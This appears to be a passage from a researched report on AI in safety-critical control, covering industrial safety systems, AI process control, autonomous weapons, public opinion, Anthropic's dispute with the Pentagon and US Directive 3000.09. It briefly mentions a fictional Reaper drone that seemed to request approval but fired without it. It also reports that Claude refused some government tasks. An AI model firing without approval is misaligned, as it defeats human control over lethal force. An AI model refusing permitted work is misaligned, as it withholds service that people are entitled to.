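A chemical plant might react two liquids in a tank at 80 °C. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water in a jacket around the tank carries away. A controller reads the temperature and adjusts two valves, one for the water and one for the liquids flowing in (the feed). Most plants use PID control, a short formula that responds to how far the temperature is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. An AI model can do the same job within fixed limits, such as a maximum feed valve opening of 60 per cent.

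Now the water pump starts to fail. The controller opens the water valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising. At 85 °C an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator sees that the water flow is low, starts a spare pump and reduces the feed, which is usually enough.

An operator who is busy with another alarm may have little time to respond. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise. This one would give off about four times as much heat at 100 °C as at 80 °C, but the same flow of cooling water at 20 °C would carry away only about a third more.

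The safety system cuts off the feed at 95 °C. A presentation from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU (2024), divides such a system into sensors, a logic solver (a small safety computer) and a final element such as a shutdown valve. Here the logic solver follows one rule, which the AI cannot override. Engineers often fit a spring that closes the valve unless electricity or air pressure holds it open, so a cut cable also stops the feed. The Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz reproduces similar requirements, based on a series of standards for industrial furnaces. The protective system's sensors must be independent of the process controls, and switching off its circuits must make the equipment safe. If the shutdown valve sticks, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure without any computer.

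The reactor's safety system shuts it down at 95 °C without waiting for human approval. Engineers approved the shutdown long before, when they chose the temperature, and people decide afterwards when the reactor may start again. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode also acts without waiting for approval, but it fires at a target, whereas the safety system only stops the reactor.

### How reliable the safety system has to be

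Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on its safety systems working correctly. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that the standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to the risk involved. Each level limits how often a system that acts only occasionally may fail when needed, or how often a system that works continuously may fail dangerously.

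| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |

Suppose the reactor would reach 95 °C once in ten years without its safety system, and the safety system fails once in 1,000 such events. The expected accident rate is 1/10 × 1/1,000 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the controller and the safety system shared a thermometer and it stuck at 80 °C, the same fault would let the reactor overheat and prevent the shutdown.

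Machine learning falls far short of the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about railways, reports that the Copenhagen Metro requires SIL 4 for the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes and SIL 3 for door control. The paper says AI models typically aim for 80–99 per cent accuracy, which is far too low, so railways do not use AI for these functions.

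A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a system may fail dangerously, whereas accuracy reflects all mistakes, many of them harmless. A program that makes one judgement a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, the program would fail dangerously about once every 28,000 hours, which is 3,600 times as often as SIL 4 allows.

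A much better program would still be hard to approve. To be 95 per cent confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100 million hours, a tester needs about 300 million hours of operation without such a failure. Running 10,000 machines continuously, that would take over three years, and a significant change to the software could mean starting again.

Developers of ordinary safety software avoid this problem by using rigorous design and checking methods, so their confidence does not rest on testing alone. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains why these methods do not fully work for machine learning. Developers design a model's learning process, but this does not determine what the model will learn. An inspector can therefore approve every line of the training code and still not know how the trained model will respond to an unusual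 reading.

An engineer's blog post, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. That guidance predates most modern machine learning. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the general requirements for a third edition. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises a newer technical report that covers both AI inside safety functions and the arrangement in the reactor, where conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.

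### Emergency stops, guarded zones and self-changing software

Factories protect people from robots mainly by keeping the two apart. A robot arm may work inside a fence with a gate, and opening the gate stops the arm. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, builds on the principles of IEC 61508, according to Promwad's *IEC 61508*.

Much of this is also law in Europe. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace an older directive. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup, so manufacturers cannot use it in place of a guard.

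Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk requires it. If a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must have a complete and accurate view of its operation and can only start it, stop it or move it to safety. The machine must be unable to operate while the supervisory function is off. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if no valid signal arrives within a set time.

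The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep the machines within a defined task and movement space, and manufacturers must block any change to the settings that could create a danger, including while the machine is learning. If self-evolving software that uses machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation does not technically define "self-evolving", and argues that the term covers more than many engineers would assume. It is unclear whether it covers a model that learned its behaviour in training but no longer changes.

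In July 2026 the EU moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of its general AI Act. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls the move deeply concerning, because AI is taking over functions that mechanical safeguards used to perform. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

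Few machines are likely to need the stricter treatment for high-risk AI soon. The British government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) says AI that only optimises performance has no safety function and is therefore not high-risk. Manufacturers thus have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep AI out of a machine's safety system.

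### Where AI already runs the process

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controls could not manage one part of the process well, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company assigned this task to AI from Yokogawa, a Japanese control-system maker.

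The AI learned by trial and error which actions earned a high score, a method called reinforcement learning. It made its early errors in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour, and for six months it only made recommendations, which operators entered by hand if they agreed. In January 2022 it took direct control for 35 days, during which nobody had to take over and the column made no substandard product. It has been in use for more than four years.

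Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. That is 40 per cent of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The figures come from Yokogawa, which sells the system, and its customer ENEOS, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. It is unclear how well the AI works after changes to the plant. Yokogawa says the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* says engineers used a shutdown to refine it. Still, ENEOS probably would not have kept the system for four years if it had caused much trouble.

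People at ENEOS chose the task, set the limits on the AI's actions and can return to conventional control at any time. The existing alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators trust the model.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia went further in 2025 by using several AI agents together to control a unit where a liquid called amine removes acidic gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the unit initially used 10–15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, with far fewer manual interventions, although a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in stages.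 Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* says the plant's safety functions stayed fully intact.

Other plants leave more to the operator. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an AI system gives early warnings and advice on alarms, and people decide what to do (Control Global, *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*). The most ambitious example is a pilot at Borouge, a plastics producer in the United Arab Emirates. Honeywell, which supplied the technology, told ManufacturingTomorrow that an autonomous control room could handle specific failures in a furnace and a gas unit without human intervention. The pilot covered only chosen failures, which is a much easier test than handling whatever might go wrong in a year of production.

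Driverless haul trucks at large mines rely more on controlled surroundings. They follow mapped roads closed to ordinary traffic, and crewed vehicles that enter the area broadcast their position. A truck stops if it detects an obstacle or loses contact with the system that coordinates the fleet. People in a control room, sometimes more than 1,000 km away, supervise the fleet, while workers at the mine maintain the trucks and deal with any that stop.

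Progress across industry as a whole is harder to judge. In a survey by Schneider Electric, which sells automation, 400 energy and chemicals executives rated their companies an average of 3.52 on an automation scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, automation corrects known problems within programmed limits, and at level 4 it also makes some operating decisions, such as switching to a spare pump. The average looks too high. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, which reports the survey, the head of an industrial software company says many of its customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

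Technical failure is only one reason people still make the decisions. The executives named high initial costs as the main barrier to autonomy, and 27 per cent named resistance to organisational change. Stephen Reynolds of the software company AVEVA says regulation and safety are reasons to leave final approval to people (*The best AI deployments in chemicals need humans in the lead*). Liability and insurance probably matter too, because a company has to explain an accident to a regulator and an insurer. A plant that shuts down unnecessarily also loses production until it is running steadily again, so its owner has reason to keep an experienced operator who can correct a problem before the safety system stops the plant.

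### What carries over to weapons

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military purposes, so it does not bind makers of military drones. Armies could still copy the methods, but the separate safety system would be the hardest to copy in full.

An independent safety device works in a reactor because temperature is easy to measure and a good guide to danger. No instrument measures whether a truck belongs to an army or a farmer. A simple, independent device on a drone could check its position or the time and block the warhead outside set limits, but it could not tell whether a truck inside those limits was carrying food. To judge that, it would need its own recognition software. That software might make the same mistakes as the main software, in which case multiplying the two failure rates to estimate the combined risk would make the weapon look much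 safer than it was.

Reliability figures also mean less against an enemy. A SIL calculation assumes that the system will face much the same conditions in use as in testing. If Russian soldiers discover a net that fools a drone's software, they will put it on every vehicle, and an error that occurred once in 1,000 tests may become routine. Plants also have to consider sabotage, but they are rarely under attack.

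An army cannot close a battlefield to civilians the way a mining company closes a road. It can use a weapon where few civilians are present, but more may enter the area after launch.

Industrial machines can often be made safe by stopping them. Shutting off the feed makes a reactor safer, and a haul truck can stand still. But if a Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, shut down as a missile approached, it would leave its crew undefended. When an attack drone breaks off, this usually protects the people near the target, but the attack is abandoned and the drone may be lost. Stopping does not always make industrial machines safer either, and the European Union does not require an emergency stop on a machine where it would not reduce the risk.

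The rule that a missing signal means "stop" would be easy to build into weapons. Trabucco's imagined Reaper fired when its operators had not answered, but its designers could have made it hold fire instead. However, if every drone broke off when it lost its link, a jammer could defeat them all, and armies adopted terminal guidance largely to avoid that. Fibre-optic drones would lose much less by following the rule.

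Gradual testing transfers better to military systems. ENEOS compared the AI's recommendations with its operators' judgement for six months before letting the AI act. An army could run target recognition in the background on drones that people fly, and compare what the software would have attacked with what the pilots chose. Analysts would have to check the pilots' choices as well, and repeat the test as the enemy changed its camouflage. The test would still produce an error rate from real missions without letting the software attack anyone.

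Keeping records would help for the same reason. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A drone usually destroys its records when it explodes, and the quadcopters in the "Terminator" test sent back no video. A drone with a working link could transmit its images and the software's choices before impact, but jamming would prevent this.

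Armies also have less reason than ENEOS to be patient with testing. While ENEOS tested its AI, operators kept adjusting two valves by hand and the column used more steam than necessary. An army that spends six months testing a useful weapon may lose soldiers in the meantime, whereas if it skips the tests, many of the people its mistakes kill will be civilians on the other side of the front.

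## What soldiers, the public and companies prefer

A weapon can pass every test an army sets and still go unused because officers, voters or a software supplier do not want a machine to make the decision. These limits are chosen, and each group imposes them differently. A ship's captain who distrusts the automatic mode of a Phalanx gun can switch it off the same day. Voters act much more slowly, through elections and parliaments, and few of them know which functions of a weapon are automatic. A supplier can write a restriction into its contract or build it into the product.

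Commanders and governments can override the preferences of soldiers, the public and companies. An admiral can order a ship's captain to switch a gun to automatic, a government at war can ignore the polls, and an army can buy its software from another company.

### A survey in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about the public. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, using quotas for age, gender and region so that each sample would resemble the country's internet users. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

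Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Within each group, the researchers intended each use to involve people less than the one before.

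The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses. Its last column shows average agreement with a separate statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Agreement was also rated from 1 to 7.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attack options | Destroying enemy units by itself | Machines should "never" decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
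| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous defence system lowest. Averaged over the nine countries, the rating was 0.42 points lower for a system that carries out attacks by itself than for software that suggests them. The comparable drop among the non-lethal uses, from recommending evacuation routes to controlling the jamming drones, was only 0.06 points. People therefore seem to object to autonomy mainly in lethal uses.

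Jungherr and colleagues say that support drops sharply at this point, but 0.42 is a modest change on a seven-point scale, and the average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The six uses are also different tasks rather than one task with varying human control, so some of the difference may be unrelated to autonomy.

Comparisons between countries are rough because people in different places may use the scale differently. Many respondents also gave no opinion. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who objected on principle to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages probably overstate support somewhat.

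The best predictor of support was a person's opinion of AI in general, measured by how far they expected it to help the economy, government planning, political parties and humanity as a whole. With other attitudes, age, gender and education held equal, each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force). Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together. It was associated with lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but the association with a favourable view of AI was about four times as strong.

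Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that these people may expect enemies to use AI and want their own country to keep up. Alternatively, some respondents may give high ratings to nearly everything. That would strengthen the associations between support and both perceived benefits and perceived risks, and could partly hide the effect of moral opposition. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it cannot show whether a change in someone's view of AI would change their view of weapons.

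### How the wording changes the answer

Across the nine countries, average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control was about 6.0. Yet the same respondents gave an average rating of 4.5 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Taken literally, these answers imply that many people supported a ban and also mildly approved of a system it would cover.

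The wording probably explains much of this. The statement phrases a principle in a way that is hard to disagree with. The scenario describes a "defence" system and "enemy" units on a battlefield, without mentioning civilians or mistakes. A campaigner and an arms manufacturer could both quote accurate figures from this survey to support opposite positions.

Older headline figures have the same weakness. A 2018 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61 per cent of people in 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Its questions, scales and countries all differ from those behind the 2026 ratings, so comparing the two does not show whether opposition has fallen.

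*The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"*, a poll by the consultancy Lone Star, found that Americans were the most resistant to unsupervised autonomy of the nationalities it covered, whereas in the Ipsos ratings they were more accepting than Britons, Germans or Finns. Lone Star's least popular option had a computer making every decision with AI "which humans may not be able to understand", so people who rejected it may have been rejecting the obscurity as much as the autonomy. The poll is undated and comes from the company's own website, which makes it weak evidence about national differences, but it shows how a few extra words can add a second issue to a question.

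### Morality, reliability and authority

Better software should reduce opposition from people who distrust a machine's accuracy, but not from those who think it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill. A commander could also refuse to let even a very reliable weapon decide when and where to attack, because an accurate and lawful strike can still come at the wrong moment, for instance by giving away an ambush.

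These motives are hard to separate in surveys. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition partly by asking whether lethal autonomous weapons are "morally unacceptable". Someone might agree because they believe machines should never kill, or because they expect these weapons to kill the wrong people.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, examined how far attitudes to autonomous weapons depend on worries about accidents, about who would be responsible for them, and about the indignity of automated killing. Opposition depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons to be more error-prone than weapons operated by humans. At least some of the public's resistance should therefore weaken if the weapons become more accurate and people believe that they have. People may doubt it, however, because most would learn about accuracy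 from the army or the manufacturer.

There is less evidence about soldiers. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) say there is limited data on how automated combat affects military personnel. They surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy because this generation will be the first to use autonomous systems routinely.

The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the American military will draw its generals and admirals. These officers could be sceptical of AI, although plans for future warfare tend to assume that soldiers will trust it automatically. Their willingness to work with it depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. That looks more like conditional acceptance than moral refusal, and engineers could meet some of the conditions.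 But the officers were mid-career students answering questions, and a drone pilot at the front might weigh speed and personal safety differently.

The wish to keep authority is clearest in what individual officers say. Ramos, whose mistaken order wounded two Rangers, still wants a person to make such decisions. A senior American special operations officer, quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), said troops must take care that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Better software would meet part of that concern, but it would not settle who decides where to use force. An officer who expects to answer for a strike would still have a reason to want to make that decision.

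### Whether Ukraine can afford restraint

The case against restraint is strongest for a country that might lose a war by holding back. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses the view that ethical debates about military AI are a luxury of peacetime. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told the outlet that under an existential threat "you will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always conflict with this to some extent. He also thinks the human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine.

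This prediction is plausible, but Ukraine's conduct so far fits it only partly. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry still requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, more than four years into the full-scale invasion. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so the requirement may be less formal than it sounds. The talks with defence companies about relaxing the requirement, and the tests in occupied Crimea, suggest it may not last.

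How much harm restraint can do depends on the weapon. An interceptor that attacks a Shahed destroys an uncrewed machine, and a delay may let the Shahed reach a block of flats. The moral objection to machines killing people hardly applies, although someone still has to make sure the interceptor does not attack a friendly aircraft. Yet the ministry's requirement, as UNITED24 Media describes it, covers interception, where Ukraine could relax the rule with the least risk to civilians.

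A drone that hunts for vehicles behind Russian lines is a much harder case. Many of the civilians it might hit are Ukrainians living under occupation, so the Ukrainian government has its own reason to be careful. The law of armed conflict also binds a defender as strictly as an attacker. The need to survive can justify accepting more risk to one's own soldiers or equipment, and perhaps shorter testing, but it does not justify treating civilian vehicles, such as a farmer's lorry, as military targets.

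### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American company Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, its chief executive wrote that the US military and intelligence agencies already used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never included mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, but the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now insisted on "any lawful use".

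Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two exceptions. He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but current AI was not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. By Amodei's reasoning, the limit on weapons could end once the models improve and proper oversight is in place. Better models would not remove his objection to surveillance, since they would only make it more effective.

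The Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that the restrictions could leave the military unsure how it might use Claude and could disable its systems during operations.

Both sides accepted that the military makes military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that private companies should not be involved in operational decisions and that the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The two sides disagreed about whether excluding a whole area of use is itself a military decision. The Pentagon was defending its authority, as a commander might, but against a supplier, and its wish to keep that authority led it to oppose a limit on autonomous weapons.

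Before the talks broke down, the department threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply-chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the label treated Claude as a danger to national security, while invoking the Act treated it as essential. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were removing Anthropic. The department then ordered its offices to stop using the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

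Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that the military was still using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The company won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished the company for criticising it (Associated Press report in Fortune's *Judge*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the Washington case is broader and covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product.

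The Washington ruling matters for other suppliers because Anthropic builds some of its limits into the product. Its contracts restrict what customers may do, and it also trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority held that this training counts as manipulating the model, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that honestly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was written for, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon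 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

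### How well these preferences hold up

Anthropic kept its restrictions even though its executives said the dispute could cost billions of dollars, but it could not stop the Department of Defense from switching suppliers. By September the department was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's restrictions cover only Claude, so whether the American military still faces the same limits depends on what the new suppliers allow.

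OpenAI, another Pentagon supplier, says its defence contracts similarly permit no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If that description is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it refused from Anthropic, and the quarrel was partly about who has the final say, or about Anthropic's public criticism. A restriction that several leading suppliers share is harder for the Pentagon to avoid. But 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court in October that its ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

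These companies have little influence over the drones in Ukraine. Jamming stops the drones from using models like Claude that run in data centres, and the V2U's builders did not need anyone's permission to use free recognition software. A supplier's refusal matters most for planning and target selection at headquarters, where the network works and the best models are hard to replace.

An enemy's use of military AI puts more pressure on governments than on companies. Semafor reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, and that one of them said adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The effect on the public looks small. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia one point less on a seven-point scale supported military AI only about 0.05 points more. However, trust in Russia is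 a poor proxy for seeing Russian drones kill people nearby, and the survey did not include Ukraine.

Casualties could push opinion either way. If an army is losing soldiers because it keeps a human in the decision, their families and commanders have a strong reason to give up that requirement. A faulty weapon that killed a busload of children would probably have the opposite effect, especially on people who object to autonomous weapons because they consider them unreliable. A few years of good results could persuade those people to accept the weapons, but a week of failures could turn them against the weapons again.

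## Rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law applies to them as it does to any weapon, but otherwise each government sets its own policy. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, is among the most detailed any government has published. It is an internal defence department order, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump told them to update it within 90 days.

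### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Human judgment here means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to approve every attack. The United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

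The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator, and explains how to get one approved. Defence officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. One official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such statement.

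Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get instructions, so it has to break off. The controls must also show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take by itself. Trabucco's imagined Reaper, which seemed to request approval but fired without it, would probably fail that requirement.

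The armed forces must test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and test it again after significant changes to its software. The directive gives no maximum error rate. It requires unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. One under secretary oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. A single figure would make little sense for both a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea and a drone that searches a town. But without any published figure, outsiders can't check whether a weapon meets the standard, as they could with the safety integrity levels used in industry.

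### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for the risks to people and objects that are not targets.

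Applied to weapons like those used at sea and in Ukraine, the rules work roughly as follows:

| Weapon | Category in the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact | Manually guided, so not covered | Not needed |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has locked on to | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles in automatic mode | Operator-supervised, defending a crewed ship | Not needed |
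| Drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at people by itself | Operator-supervised, but aimed at people | Needed twice |

The exemption for defensive guns applies only when they attack materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests and meet the human-judgment requirement.

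A weapon's classification depends on how the department intends to use it as well as on what its software can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Its software can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the department intends to use such a drone only that way, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. A commander who later wanted it to attack by itself would need approval first, even if this only required changing a setting.

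In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the testing rules or the human-judgment requirement. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, the department must also send the defence committees a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had undergone or would undergo the review. The public therefore cannot tell how often the review has stopped a weapon, or whether it ever has.

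Evidence on how well the department follows its own AI guidelines is limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

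These principles come from a memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse, because the office that helps teach the rest of the department about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

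The American military also has a doctrine for choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the document in June, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would go from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

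As Bloomberg quotes it, the statement is a forecast, so it does not authorise any weapon or override Directive 3000.09. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

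The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe how the department uses AI now, but it does not commit the department to continuing that way, and the doctrine shows that military planners expect the practice to change.

### The order to revise the directive

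The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the update to the directive and requires a review of it every year. The memorandum's general aim is to speed up the use of AI, and it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. But it doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change, or whether the rules on human judgment should be loosened.

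It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to take corrective action as needed. A supervisor with an abort button would meet that definition, and an office that discovers a mistaken strike the next day and corrects the software before the next mission arguably would too. On its own, the definition is therefore weaker than the directive's existing requirement, which concerns judgment over the use of force itself.

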